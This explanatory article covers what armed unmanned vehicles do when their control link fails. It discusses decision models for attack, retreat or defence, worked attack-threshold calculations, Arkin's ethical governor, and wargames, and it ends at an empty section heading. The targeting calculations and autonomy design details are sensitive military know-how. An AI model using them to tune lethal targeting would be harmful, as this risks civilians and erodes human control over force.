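# How unmanned combat vehicles decide to attack, retreat or defend without communications, and what control people keep

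## What a combat vehicle loses when its link fails

An unmanned combat vehicle is an armed aircraft, ground vehicle, boat or submarine with nobody aboard. The term covers both large reusable machines, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, and cheap one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they hit. Most of these vehicles depend on a data link, usually by radio, that lets a remote operator watch and steer them. In war the link often breaks. Link loss means that the operator and vehicle can no longer exchange commands, video or status reports. The vehicle then returns, waits, carries on or shuts down, depending on the fallback behaviour people have set for it. A survey drone that loses contact mainly endangers other air traffic, but an armed vehicle may be halfway through an attack, and its operator can neither see what it is about to hit nor call it off.

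### What the link carries

*Survey on Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) describes waypoints, flight commands and mission plans going out to the aircraft, while its position, system health and sensor data come back. Pilots call these the uplink and the downlink, and CFI Notebook's training page *Lost Link* counts the failure of either one as a lost link. If only the uplink fails, an operator can watch an attack go wrong but can't intervene. An operator who loses only the downlink can still send an order to abort, but must decide whether to do so without information from the vehicle.

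How much a vehicle loses also depends on how much it was already doing itself. Gallo (2023), in *Stochastic High Fidelity Autonomous Fixed Wing Aircraft Flight Simulator*, contrasts remotely controlled aircraft, which need constant commands, with autonomous ones, which carry out objectives uploaded earlier and keep going when contact ends. Many aircraft fall in between. Their onboard controller keeps them steady and clear of obstacles while the ground station assigns routes and tasks, and Wang and colleagues think such an aircraft can operate alone for a while. All of this concerns flying, and an autopilot that can hold height and course may have no way to tell a military truck from a civilian one.

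### Why links fail

Jamming is radio transmission meant to drown out an opponent's control, video or navigation signals. In open air, the power that reaches a receiver falls with the square of the distance, so a jammer's signal from one kilometre away is a hundred times stronger at the drone than that of an equally powerful transmitter ten kilometres away. Jammers tend to stand near the things they protect, so a drone is most likely to lose its link to the operator close to the target, in the last part of an attack. That is also when it flies lowest and when a hill or a row of houses is most likely to block the signal.

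A link can also fail without jamming. CFI Notebook lists interference, faulty equipment, terrain and excessive distance as causes. Battle damage to an antenna has the same effect as a fault. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, but cables snag and snap. Crews also cut the link on purpose, because an enemy can locate a transmitter by its emissions. The vehicle then runs under radio silence, as cut off as a jammed one, but the loss is planned. Designers should expect such losses. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) lists jamming and degraded communications among the ordinary causes of weapon failure, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes operations in places without reliable communications as the expected military use of autonomous weapons.

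Delay is less serious than losing the link. In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, a study of civilian road vehicles, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) note that a remote driver's control gets worse as the delay grows, and that slower driving or a route with better coverage can compensate. Neither helps once the connection is lost completely. A vehicle's computer cannot tell at once whether a message is late or will never arrive, so someone has to set how long it waits before treating the link as lost. A short wait causes needless retreats, while a long one leaves an armed vehicle moving with nobody in charge of it. In one of the procedures that Fern and colleagues simulated for air traffic controllers, the aircraft turned for home one minute after it lost the link.

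Losing satellite navigation, which gives the vehicle its position, is a separate failure from losing the link to its operator, though jamming often causes both together. An aircraft usually has other sensors to fall back on. Gallo lists accelerometers, gyroscopes, magnetometers, air-speed instruments and cameras, with errors that grow as the equipment gets smaller and lighter, which is a problem for cheap drones. *Drone Lost Link Fail-Safe Configuration*, a guide from the vendor TacLink C2, warns that a drone with poor satellite reception may start its return without a known home position.

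### Air, land, surface and under water

Aircraft get the best reception because height gives them a clear line of sight to the operator or a satellite. They also have the least time after losing the link, because a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop and a hovering one drains its battery in minutes. Whatever they do next has to end in a landing, a crash or an attack.

Braking to a standstill is the obvious fallback for a ground vehicle that loses its link, but it can cause collisions. Brettin and colleagues simulated it in city traffic, using about 186,000 starting situations drawn from recorded driving. They found high collision rates, because the driver behind cannot see that the connection has failed and does not expect the car in front to brake. They present the simulation as proof that such crashes are plausible and do not estimate how common they would be. A military convoy has the same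 problem, and a halted vehicle is also an easy target and may be captured. Ground vehicles also lose contact more readily than aircraft, because walls and ridges block the signal.

Boats sit low on the water, so the horizon blocks direct radio at short range and operators rely on satellites or relay aircraft. A boat that stops its engine drifts with the wind and current, possibly into the path of other ships or into enemy hands.

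Seawater absorbs ordinary radio waves within a very short distance, so a submerged vehicle has no live video or steering link to lose. Sound travels further, but it is slow and can carry little data. At roughly 1,500 metres a second, a message takes ten seconds to travel fifteen kilometres. The vehicle can come up and raise an antenna, but this may give away its position. Because a submarine is normally out of contact, its owners must make decisions in advance that an aircraft's operator might make during the mission.

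### Attack, retreat and defence

A vehicle that loses its link may finish attacking a target that an operator has already chosen, or it may choose a new target itself. In the first case, it uses terminal guidance, the onboard steering that covers the last part of an attack. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American one-way attack drone, could pursue a chosen target after losing contact, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, although operators flew them until the final dive. An example of the second case is the Israeli Harpy, which has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s.

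The dividing line is target selection, which means identifying a particular object, or a discrete group of objects, to attack. Under the Department of Defense's definitions, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is doubtful that anyone selected those targets. Losing the link adds to the doubt because nobody can look again and confirm the targets.

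Retreat has more variants than the word suggests:

- The vehicle returns to base, often along the route by which it came. Fern and colleagues drew their return procedures partly from an MQ-9 flight manual.
- It waits somewhere safe for the link to come back. The U.S. Air Force planned for the RQ-7B Shadow, a small reconnaissance drone, to go to a fixed holding point and then to a landing site if contact stayed lost. Crews load the procedure before launch.
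- It disables itself, by landing, shutting down, ditching or making its warhead safe. The Shadow's holding point doubled as the place to ditch.

A one-way attack drone often has no means of landing, so retreat usually means losing the drone, which gives its programmers less reason to choose it. People on the ground also can't always count on a drone to retreat. In *What Happens When a Drone Loses Its Way?*, Mark reports on a US Army drone that failed to come home automatically. A 2012 student project at George Mason University, *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, found that manufacturers and operators used different lost-link procedures, so air traffic controllers had to guess what a drone would do.

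Defence covers evading, holding a position and firing back. A drone may drop behind a ridge, or a ground vehicle may stay at a crossroads with its sensors running, without any decision to use force. Firing back requires that decision, much as an attack does, and unless an operator picked the attacker beforehand, the vehicle's computer has to select the target. Firing back is easier to justify against an incoming missile than against a person who might be a soldier or a civilian.

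Programmers can combine these behaviours. An aircraft might evade first, wait ten minutes, and then go home, or it might finish an attack it has begun but not start another.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on these weapons classify them by a human's role in the "loop" of finding and attacking a target. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early call for a ban, popularised three terms for these roles, and DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) still uses them in much the same sense. The Congressional Research Service matches them to the Department of Defense's categories as follows.

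| Position of the human | US category | What the operator does | What link loss does |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous weapon | Selects every target or specific group of targets | Ends new selections; an attack on a target already selected may run on |
| On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | Watches, and can stop an attack | Removes the power to stop it |
| Out of the loop | Autonomous weapon | Activates the weapon, which then selects and engages targets without further action by an operator | Changes nothing in how it picks targets |

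The Department of Defense counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous weapons, so the last two rows overlap. Wang and colleagues call an aircraft with a human on the loop "semi-autonomous" because they are grading how it flies rather than how it picks targets. The same machine can also fit different rows depending on how people choose to operate it. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. According to Just Security, its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to approve each attack, which puts the human in the loop.

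States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft by the expert group that meets there, has a similar core definition of such a weapon as a system that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The group's chair later told a UN preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In the UN talks that month, the chair also said that a system that selects objects within a given class of targets still fits the description. An order to attack any tank in a certain valley therefore does not make a weapon semi-autonomous on either the American or the Geneva reading.

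When a combat vehicle loses its link, its operator can no longer veto an attack. Suppose an armed drone is circling over a road under an operator-supervised setting, in which it attacks a target fifteen seconds after marking it unless the operator objects. It marks a truck, but the operator sees children climbing out of the back and presses abort, and the drone breaks off. An hour later a jammer cuts the link, and the drone marks a second truck. No objection can reach it, so it attacks after fifteen seconds, just as it would if the operator had looked and agreed. A drone that had to wait for approval would have held its fire, because no approval could reach it.

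Designers can have the vehicle stop attacking when contact ends, but then it cannot attack in the places where armies most want to use it. If it is to keep attacking, people have to exercise their control beforehand. They can approve later attacks before launch or before the link fails (prior authorisation), and they can restrict the area, time, target type and number of attacks (engagement limits). Human Rights Watch anticipated part of this problem in 2012, when it classed weapons with very limited human supervision as effectively out of the loop.

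The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, sets the requirements those advance decisions must meet. Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, including calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

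Evidence about how vehicles choose in practice comes from several sources, which differ in what they can show. Mathematical models can identify the best choice under stated assumptions about fuel, threat and the target's value, but their results are only as good as those assumptions. Simulations and field tests with the link cut show whether a vehicle behaves as its designers intended, usually in conditions the designers picked. Combat records come from real jamming and real enemies, but armies and manufacturers decide what to release, and a drone that disappears leaves little to examine. Reports of drones that chose their own targets can make it plausible that such attacks have happened, but they seldom establish whether a person or a computer selected the target. Studies of operators, officers and the public measure how people supervise machines and what they say they would accept, which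 may not be how they act under fire.

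## Models for choosing between attack, retreat and defence

After an unmanned combat vehicle loses its link, people can influence it only through what they put into its computer beforehand. Engineers may have written rules for each situation, given values to good and bad results, or trained a neural network in simulation. These methods settle the outcome at different times, and some make the vehicle's behaviour much easier to predict before launch. Many designs mix them. *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* (Young and Kott, 2016) found that most proposed designs for robot teams combined planning ahead with direct reactions to sensor readings.

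### Fixed rules

A finite state machine is a set of modes, such as "transit", "hold" and "return", and the conditions for switching between them. PX4, open-source autopilot software for civil drones, works this way after link loss. According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the aircraft normally holds its position for a set number of seconds, in case contact comes back or the user takes over, and then carries out the action its owner chose in advance. The choices include returning, landing, stopping the motors and ending the flight. If two faults occur at once, the aircraft takes the more severe action. For example, a drone set to return when it loses the ground station and to land when it loses manual control will land if it loses both.

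PX4 has no attack action. An armed vehicle needs additional modes, and the conditions for entering them are harder to define because software has to infer from an image whether an enemy vehicle is in view, whereas it can measure battery level.

People decide what a state machine will do when they write its conditions. The same inputs always produce the same action, so the vehicle is very predictable in the situations its programmers anticipated. Problems arise in situations the conditions don't cover. For example, PX4 can send an aircraft home when it has just enough battery left for the journey. But its documentation warns that if the software has no estimate of the remaining flight time, the aircraft is never sent home this way and no alert appears. This can happen because someone forgot to enter the battery's capacity. Covering every situation also takes much more work as modes are added,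 because four modes allow 12 possible switches between them and twelve allow 132.

A behaviour tree arranges the same decisions as branches in order of priority, and the computer works through it from the top again and again. A simple tree for an armed drone after link loss might read:

1. If a missile is approaching, evade it.
2. If the link has been down for ten minutes, go home.
3. If an operator approved a target and it is still in view, continue the attack.
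4. Otherwise, hold position.

Swapping lines 2 and 3 makes the drone finish its attack before it goes home. In *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (2024), Iovino, Förster and colleagues had a robot fetch and deliver objects under each design. The robot behaved the same under both, but the behavior tree was easier to maintain as the task became more complicated.

Designers of combat software have used such orderings to put defence ahead of attack. In *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024), a simulated combat aircraft first avoids crashing, then escapes any pursuer, and only then manoeuvres against its opponent. If it is too low, it climbs, even when the opponent is in front of it.

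*The Combat Causal Reasoner Approach to Robotic Control* (Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues, 2010) describes an older field test, of a ground robot that chose among six ranked "plays". Following the squad's machine gunner ranked lowest and shielding an incapacitated soldier ranked highest, with fire support and fetching ammunition in between. For fire support, the robot took its target from the direction in which the soldiers were aiming, so the soldiers still selected the target. Most of the facts behind the robot's choices came over a network from sensors on the soldiers and their weapons. Jamming this network would have left the robot's rules intact but cut off most of the information they needed.

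Even a short list of rules can produce behaviour that nobody intended. Iovino and colleagues describe a robot whose behaviour tree had two conditions in the wrong order. The robot drove to the delivery point, found that it was not carrying the object, set off to fetch it, and then turned back because it was no longer at the delivery point. It would have repeated this forever. A combat vehicle with one rule for getting close enough to attack and another for staying far enough away to be safe could move back and forth in the same way while exposed to the enemy.

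Software can search for such faults before launch. In *BehaVerify*, Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026) present a tool that checks a behaviour tree against every situation its model allows. They used it on a drone's tree published by other researchers and found that the tree could break the rule that the drone must land when its battery becomes critical. If the drone was already responding to an earlier low-battery warning, the tree resumed that branch without checking the battery again, so it missed the critical warning. The earlier researchers had also used a checking tool, but they had not listed landing on a critical battery among the properties to check. Fixed rules are the most predictable method available, and this kind of proof makes them more predictable, but it covers only the requirements that someone has written down.

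### Scoring the options

Rules work poorly when several considerations conflict, so engineers often have the computer score each option and choose the one with the highest score. The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) describes an experimental vehicle that chose routes this way, with a planner that scored stretches of ground by length, slope, obstacles and other factors. Developers set the weight of each factor by rule of thumb, and the council thought that finding good weights for every terrain and kind of weather would take a lot of experimentation.

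The same method can decide whether to attack. Take some invented values: a hit on an enemy is worth +10, a hit on a non-target −100, and withdrawal −1. Let *p* be the probability that the object in view is an enemy, and assume that every attack hits. The expected value of an option is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability:

- Attack: 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 110*p* − 100
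- Withdraw: −1

Attack scores higher when 110*p* − 100 is greater than −1, which means when *p* is above 0.90.

Suppose someone changes the penalty for hitting a non-target from −100 to −20. Attack then scores 30*p* − 20, and the threshold falls to 0.63. The sensors, weapon and recognition software are unchanged, but the vehicle will now attack some objects that have more than a one-in-three chance of not being a target.

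The score given to withdrawal also affects the decision. A one-way attack drone is usually lost even if it retreats, so programmers might score withdrawal at −10 instead of −1. With the penalty still at −100, the threshold for attacking drops from 0.90 to 0.82. This may make financial sense, but it puts people near the target at greater risk because the drone is hard to recover.

The vehicle may also be able to wait. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the link returns and a person then decides correctly, so that the vehicle attacks an enemy and leaves anything else alone. If the link does not return, it withdraws. Waiting also exposes it to enemy fire, at a cost of 1. The score is:

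- Wait: 0.3 × [10*p* − (1 − *p*)] + 0.7 × (−1) − 1 = 3.3*p* − 2

With the original penalty of −100, attack must now be better than both waiting and withdrawal, which raises the threshold for attack from 0.90 to about 0.92. Waiting is better than withdrawal when *p* is above about 0.30.

| Probability of an enemy | Attack | Wait | Withdraw | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −78.0 | −1.3 | −1.0 | Withdraw |
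| 0.50 | −45.0 | −0.4 | −1.0 | Wait |
| 0.85 | −6.5 | 0.8 | −1.0 | Wait |
| 0.91 | 0.1 | 1.0 | −1.0 | Wait |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 1.1 | −1.0 | Attack |

The chance of regaining contact with an operator affects the middle of the table more than the attack threshold. If it falls from 0.3 to 0.1, waiting is not the best option at any value of *p*. An exposure cost of 3 has the same result. Whoever enters these figures before launch is guessing how long the enemy will keep jamming, and a pessimistic guess removes the only option that could bring a human back into the decision.

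Anyone who has the weights and *p* can easily audit the method by recomputing the choice on paper, but it is much harder to know whether *p* is right.

### How common real targets are

The probability that a flagged object is a target depends on both the detector's accuracy and the base rate, which is the share of real targets among all the objects the detector looks at. For example, a detector that finds 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles might be sent over two areas with 1,000 vehicles each.

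| | 20 of 1,000 are military | 800 of 1,000 are military |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles flagged | 19 | 760 |
| Other vehicles flagged | 19.6 | 4 |
| Share of flags that are right | 49% | 99.5% |

In the area with few military vehicles, about half the flags are wrong, even though the detector works as specified. If a programmer mistook the 95% detection rate for the probability that a flagged vehicle is military, the computer would score an attack at +4.5 and go ahead, although the true score is about −46.

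With this detector, about 160 of the 1,000 vehicles must be military for a flag to clear the 0.90 threshold. Even if the detector wrongly flagged only 0.2% of non-military vehicles, a tenfold improvement, a flag in the area with 20 military vehicles would be right about 91% of the time, only just above the threshold.

Missed targets and false alarms also trade off against each other. The National Research Council reported in 2002 that software which found most pedestrians also raised many false alarms, and in 2016 Young and Kott still called balancing the two the main open problem in detecting people. Recognition software has improved enormously since then, but the trade-off applies to any detector that makes mistakes, and armies will be tempted to use a better detector in places where they would not have risked a worse one.

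The weights and the permitted area, both set by people before launch, therefore matter a great deal. Raising the penalty for hitting a non-target means the vehicle must be more certain of a target before it attacks. Confining the vehicle to ground where nearly all vehicles are military makes each flag more likely to be correct, without any change to the software. Both are forms of human control that still work after the link is lost, and I expect most commanders would find a line on a map easier to reason about than a penalty of −100.

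An area limit also goes out of date. If a town empties overnight and families drive out along a road that planners marked as a military route, a smaller share of the traffic there is military, and nobody can pass this on to a vehicle that has lost its link. A short time limit reduces this risk. The boundary also needs a margin. PX4's ordinary geofence, a virtual fence around the permitted flying area, acts only after the aircraft has crossed it. The documentation therefore recommends a second fence further in when the aircraft must not cross the boundary. This kind of fence limits only where the aircraft flies, so a missile fired from inside it can travel well beyond it.

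### Looking again before acting

In the waiting option above, the vehicle had one chance to get better information, from a person. A vehicle can also gather information itself, for example by circling a truck to see its other side. Engineers model such choices as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought techniques for solving POMDPs from operations research into artificial intelligence.

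A POMDP lists the possible states of the world, the actions, and the observations the vehicle might make. It also needs the probability that each action changes the state, the probability of each observation in each state, and a reward for every combination of state and action. Since the vehicle can't see the true state, its computer keeps a belief, which is a probability for every state. After each action and observation it updates the belief *b* by Bayes' rule:

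new *b*(*s′*) ∝ P(observation | *s′*, action) × Σ P(*s′* | *s*, action) × *b*(*s*)

The sum on the right predicts how the world may have changed from each earlier state *s*, and the factor before it corrects the prediction using the new observation. The prediction is easy to leave out by mistake, as Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) acknowledge they did in an earlier version of *Belief-State Engine*. For a combat vehicle, the prediction covers the possibility that the tank has driven off in the past ten minutes and that the shape now under the trees is a tractor.

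The standard teaching example happens to use the same values as the attack example. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) describes an agent standing before two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. The agent gains 10 for finding the treasure, loses 100 for finding the tiger, and loses 1 each time it listens. Each time it listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85.

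At the start, the belief that the tiger is behind either door is 0.5. One roar from the left raises the belief for the left-hand door to 0.85. Opening the right-hand door would then score −6.5 on average, which is worse than listening again. A second roar from the left raises the belief to 0.97 and the average score to about +6.7, while a roar from the right would have returned the belief to 0.5. *Convex Is Back* (2025) sets out the best policy, which is to listen until the belief for one door passes a threshold and then open the other door. If only the next step counts, the threshold is 0.90. Over a longer run, it also depends on the accuracy of the hearing and the value of later rounds.

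Unlike the tiger's roars, repeated looks at a lorry are often not independent. If a tarpaulin makes a grain lorry look like a missile launcher, a second picture from the same camera will probably show the same thing. A computer that treats the second picture as new evidence will assign a higher probability to a launcher, even though it has no new information. Looking from another angle or with a different kind of sensor provides better evidence, but uses fuel and takes time under fire.

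People control a POMDP's decisions through the rewards, as in simple scoring, and through the model's probabilities, which Lauri and colleagues note come from an expert or from data. These decisions are harder to predict than those of a rule. Exact solutions are practical only for problems with up to a few dozen states, so planners approximate the solutions to larger ones. Some planners compute a complete policy before the mission, which engineers can at least inspect. Others compute each action during the mission from the current belief, so a commander has no list of the vehicle's future choices to approve.

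Engineers can still test whether a planner's choices make sense. *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2020) describes a method in which an expert writes a general rule, such as opening a door only when sufficiently confident of finding the treasure, and the planner's decisions are checked for any that do not fit. An army could use this method to review recorded test flights, but it would need to find the odd decisions before the vehicle made them in combat.

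### Teams that cannot talk

Jamming can cut vehicles off from each other as well as from their operators. Two drones that both see a tank may then both attack it, or each may leave it to the other. A decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP) models this situation. The team shares one reward, but each vehicle acts only on what it has seen and done itself.

Finding the best plan for such a team is extremely hard. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, explains why by counting the possible policies. If a drone decides four times whether to attack, withdraw or wait, and receives one of two signals between decisions, its policy has to cover 15 possible histories. That gives 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, possible policies for one drone and about 206 trillion pairs of policies for two. Real vehicles have far more signals and decisions, so engineers approximate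 the best plan or simplify the problem.

One simplification is to put a single robot in charge. Young and Kott describe a "chief" that receives the mission from a human, assigns tasks to the other robots and revises the plan as reports come in. People then have only one machine to instruct, but the arrangement fails if the chief loses contact with its team. Where contact is rare, Young and Kott suggest that the robots tell each other mainly who will do what, and when and where they expect to meet again.

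Dividing the work before launch is cruder but more predictable, and it lets a team keep to an engagement limit without communications. Suppose that six drones may make two attacks between them. Once they lose contact, none can detect how many attacks the others have made, so the limit holds only if people have already assigned the two attacks to particular drones. The drawback is that if those drones crash, the team loses its attacks.

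### Policies learned in simulation

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions in a simulator, receives rewards, and adjusts a neural network to earn more reward. Vehicle teams usually learn through what Amato calls centralised training for decentralised execution. During training, the software can use information that no single vehicle will have in the field, such as the true position of every enemy and the plans of every teammate. A common version trains a "critic", which uses this extra information to estimate how well the team is doing, and one "actor" per vehicle, which chooses actions from that vehicle's own observations. After training, engineers remove the critic and each actor runs alone. The vehicles may still cooperate without communicating because their actors learned together.

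Machine learning appeals to armed forces because nobody has to write the tactics down. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) describes the traditional process, in which programmers interview experts and turn the answers into rules, as slow and apt to lose knowledge. However, the reasons for a neural network's actions are only implicit in its weights, so an engineer cannot read them as they could read a behaviour tree to find the branch that sent a drone home.

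People still determine what the policy does, but indirectly, by choosing the reward and the simulated situations. Gorton and colleagues note that a fighter pilot has to balance the mission against fuel, safety and the risk of detection. Whoever trains a policy to replace the pilot has to decide how much weight each aim gets. Designers also add small intermediate rewards to speed up learning, but a bonus for closing in on the opponent could lead the finished policy to close in when it should retreat. And if the simulated communications link never fails, the policy gets no practice in acting without one.

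A high win rate in simulated combat does not show how a policy behaves in an unusual situation. In a small example, Serbinowska and colleagues trained two networks to steer a drone to its goal on a grid of 100 squares with 22 obstacles. One reached 100% accuracy on its training data and the other 99.95%. Using their tool, they proved that neither would ever fly the drone into an obstacle, but found that the less accurate one could leave it standing still forever, short of its goal. An average score hides this sort of failure because the error is rare. The drone never gets past it, though, because it stays in the same square and repeats the error at every step.

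The proof was possible because each network took only four whole numbers as input. The tool checked all 10,000 combinations. Nobody can check every picture a camera might take. Learned policies are currently the hardest of these methods to predict, so it seems sensible to put fixed limits around them.

### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed such a limit in the late 2000s with support from the US Army. His "ethical governor" filters the actions that software proposes before the hardware carries them out, and does not look for targets itself. Just Security's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, a synopsis of Arkin's 2009 book, presents the governor as one of four parts of a design whose constraints come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

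When the control software proposes an attack, the governor works through these steps:

1. It turns sensor data and mission information into plain statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
2. It compares them with a list of prohibitions. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. It checks whether the mission's rules positively require an attack on this target. If they don't, it blocks the attack.
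4. It searches the available weapons and release positions for the combination that should do the least harm to civilians and buildings. If the harm is still too great for the target's importance, it blocks the attack.

The default is to hold fire. Prohibitions drawn from the laws of war stay in place from mission to mission, and changing them requires permission from two people. Commanders separately add rules for each mission. They must also explicitly accept responsibility before launch, which is a form of prior authorisation.

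Arkin demonstrated the governor on a simulated aircraft. In one scenario, enemy soldiers were attending a funeral inside the permitted zone. The control software proposed to attack them, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural site. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a way to bomb the convoy that spared both buildings, and allowed it, although the people in the taxi might die. It used a table that listed how much civilian harm was tolerable for targets of each importance, on a scale from 1 to 5. The values were hypothetical. A governor for actual use would need real ones, and whoever set them would be deciding how many civilian deaths to accept in order to destroy a target such as the convoy.

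A filter has an advantage over scoring because it forbids bombing a hospital no matter how many tanks the attack would destroy. People can also inspect its rules, even when a neural network proposes the attacks. But the governor relies on the same sensors as the rest of the vehicle. Arkin assumed that machines would eventually be able to tell fighters from civilians and report how certain they were. If the recognition software labels a school bus as a troop carrier, the governor will apply the rules for troop carriers to the bus.

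### What the models leave out

All these calculations assume that *p* is accurate. A system is well calibrated if, among the objects it rates at 0.95, about 95% really are enemies. If only 80% are, the computer scores each of these attacks at +4.5 when the true value is −12, and every decision still looks correct in the vehicle's own log. A system that is well calibrated on a test range may not be in fog, or when it encounters a new kind of camouflage or a different country's lorries.

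The problem remains with newer AI. Chattopadhayay and Halder report that agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, tend to commit too early when evidence is ambiguous and can become overconfident after a single informative observation. They had a separate program track the probabilities and gave the language model only the resulting belief. This improved both results and calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy) on the tiger problem and on a simulated attack on a computer network. However, the program had a correct model of each environment, and in combat an enemy will try to make the vehicle's model wrong.

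An enemy can build decoys, hide weapons under civilian covers, or imitate the signals a sensor is built to detect. Young and Kott thought an intelligent adversary could easily fool the simple acoustic sensors that soldiers might leave to guard a building. The 2% error rate in the detector example is for undisguised vehicles. Once the enemy learns which shapes trigger an attack, the rate from past tests no longer applies, and civilians who drive similar vehicles are in more danger.

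An enemy that uses deception can also exploit predictable behaviour. If it knows that a vehicle goes home after ten minutes without a link, it can defeat the vehicle with just a jammer. Gorton and colleagues describe a similar problem in pilot training, where simulated opponents act so predictably that instructors have to control many of their actions by hand. A designer could make the vehicle choose at random between returning and waiting. It would probably be better to keep the rules on attack fixed, because few commanders would want a weapon that decides at random whether to attack.

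Some values are also hard to express as numbers. The example scores a hit on a non-target at −100, whether it is an empty shed or a bus with forty passengers. Engineers could add a penalty for each person, but then enough gains would outweigh any loss. At +10 each, eleven hits on enemies would outweigh one hit on a civilian at −100. The legal rule of distinction does not permit this trade, and the rule of proportionality sets no numerical ratio between military gain and civilian harm.

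The single probability *p* also does not distinguish lawful targets from other enemies. Soldiers who are surrendering, or who are wounded and out of the fight, are enemies but not lawful targets, yet a vehicle using the scoring model would attack them because *p* is close to 1. Arkin's design has a separate branch for this case, in which the vehicle holds its fire and notifies friendly forces to take the soldier prisoner. After losing its link, the vehicle can still hold its fire but cannot notify them.

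## Simulations and field tests with the link cut

Controlled tests can replace some of the assumed numbers in these models with measured ones. An ideal test of link loss would cut the radio partway through an attack, place civilian vehicles and decoys among the targets, and score the vehicle for what it left alone as well as what it hit. The tests that armies and companies publicised in 2026 fall well short of this. Often people only stopped steering, and nobody reported switching off the radio. These tests show that onboard software can finish an attack, but they don't show what the vehicle does when its computer has to detect that the link is lost, or whether a person could still have called the attack off.

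### Wargames

In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game in which a company-sized American force fought a Russian one. They wrote new rules for remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles, including their vulnerability to countermeasures such as jamming. Participants played one baseline game and one with the AI rules. The remotely operated vehicles had clear disadvantages compared with both autonomous and crewed vehicles, and opponents found these easy to exploit.

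The researchers wrote the effects of jamming into the rules, so the games show how people respond to that weakness, not how large it is. Two games are also too few to show how much the outcome varies. Because the opposing reconnaissance and artillery were limited, the Russian side could stay in place, which made it easier for the autonomous vehicles to find.

The more useful result may be that the players sent the vehicles ahead as armed scouts and often, explicitly, as bait. A commander who uses a vehicle as bait has little reason to have it retreat when the link fails.

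*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), an exploratory RAND report on how autonomous systems might change a crisis between states, describes the other game. Players set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. The report also concludes that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals between opponents, especially attempts to de-escalate. Losing the link adds to this problem. If the other side offers to pull back after a vehicle has lost contact, its owners cannot tell it, and it will follow the orders it had when the crisis was at its worst. One exploratory game can show that such a chain of events is possible, but not how likely it is.

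*Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026) describes a more recent wargame for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, about long-range underwater drones in a conflict over Taiwan. These drones are out of contact most of the time anyway. They showed promise for surveillance before the fighting, for dealing with mines and for swarming attacks in chokepoints, but were vulnerable in the shallow, narrow waters of the Taiwan Strait. Garlauskas rates them as useful but not decisive. A chokepoint suits a weapon that cannot communicate, because enemy ships have to pass through it. But merchant ships use the same waters, so real targets may be a small share of the traffic.

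### What a lost message costs a team

Wargames are poor at measuring how much a team suffers as its messages go missing. A small calculation gives some idea. Suppose two drones face two tanks. The first drone picks a tank at random and announces its choice. If the second receives the message, it takes the other tank, and if not, it also picks at random. Let *q* be the share of messages that get through. The probability that the drones attack both tanks is:

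*q* + (1 − *q*)/2

This comes to 100% with perfect communications, 75% when half the messages are lost and 50% when all of them are. Larger teams do worse. Three drones that choose among three tanks without messages cover all three only 22% of the time.

Assigning the tanks before launch avoids this loss, but American programmes have long sought a more flexible method. In the 2010s DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the CODE programme to develop groups of drones that could keep cooperating under one supervisor when communications were poor. The Air Force's Golden Horde project applied a similar idea to bombs and missiles, which were meant to divide targets among themselves after release.

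The calculation counts only tanks attacked and gives the drones no option to withdraw. Any simulation that rewards only hits is similarly biased against withdrawal. A drone that returned whenever it was unsure of a target would score worse, even if it had correctly avoided attacking a tractor.

### The Brave1 trial

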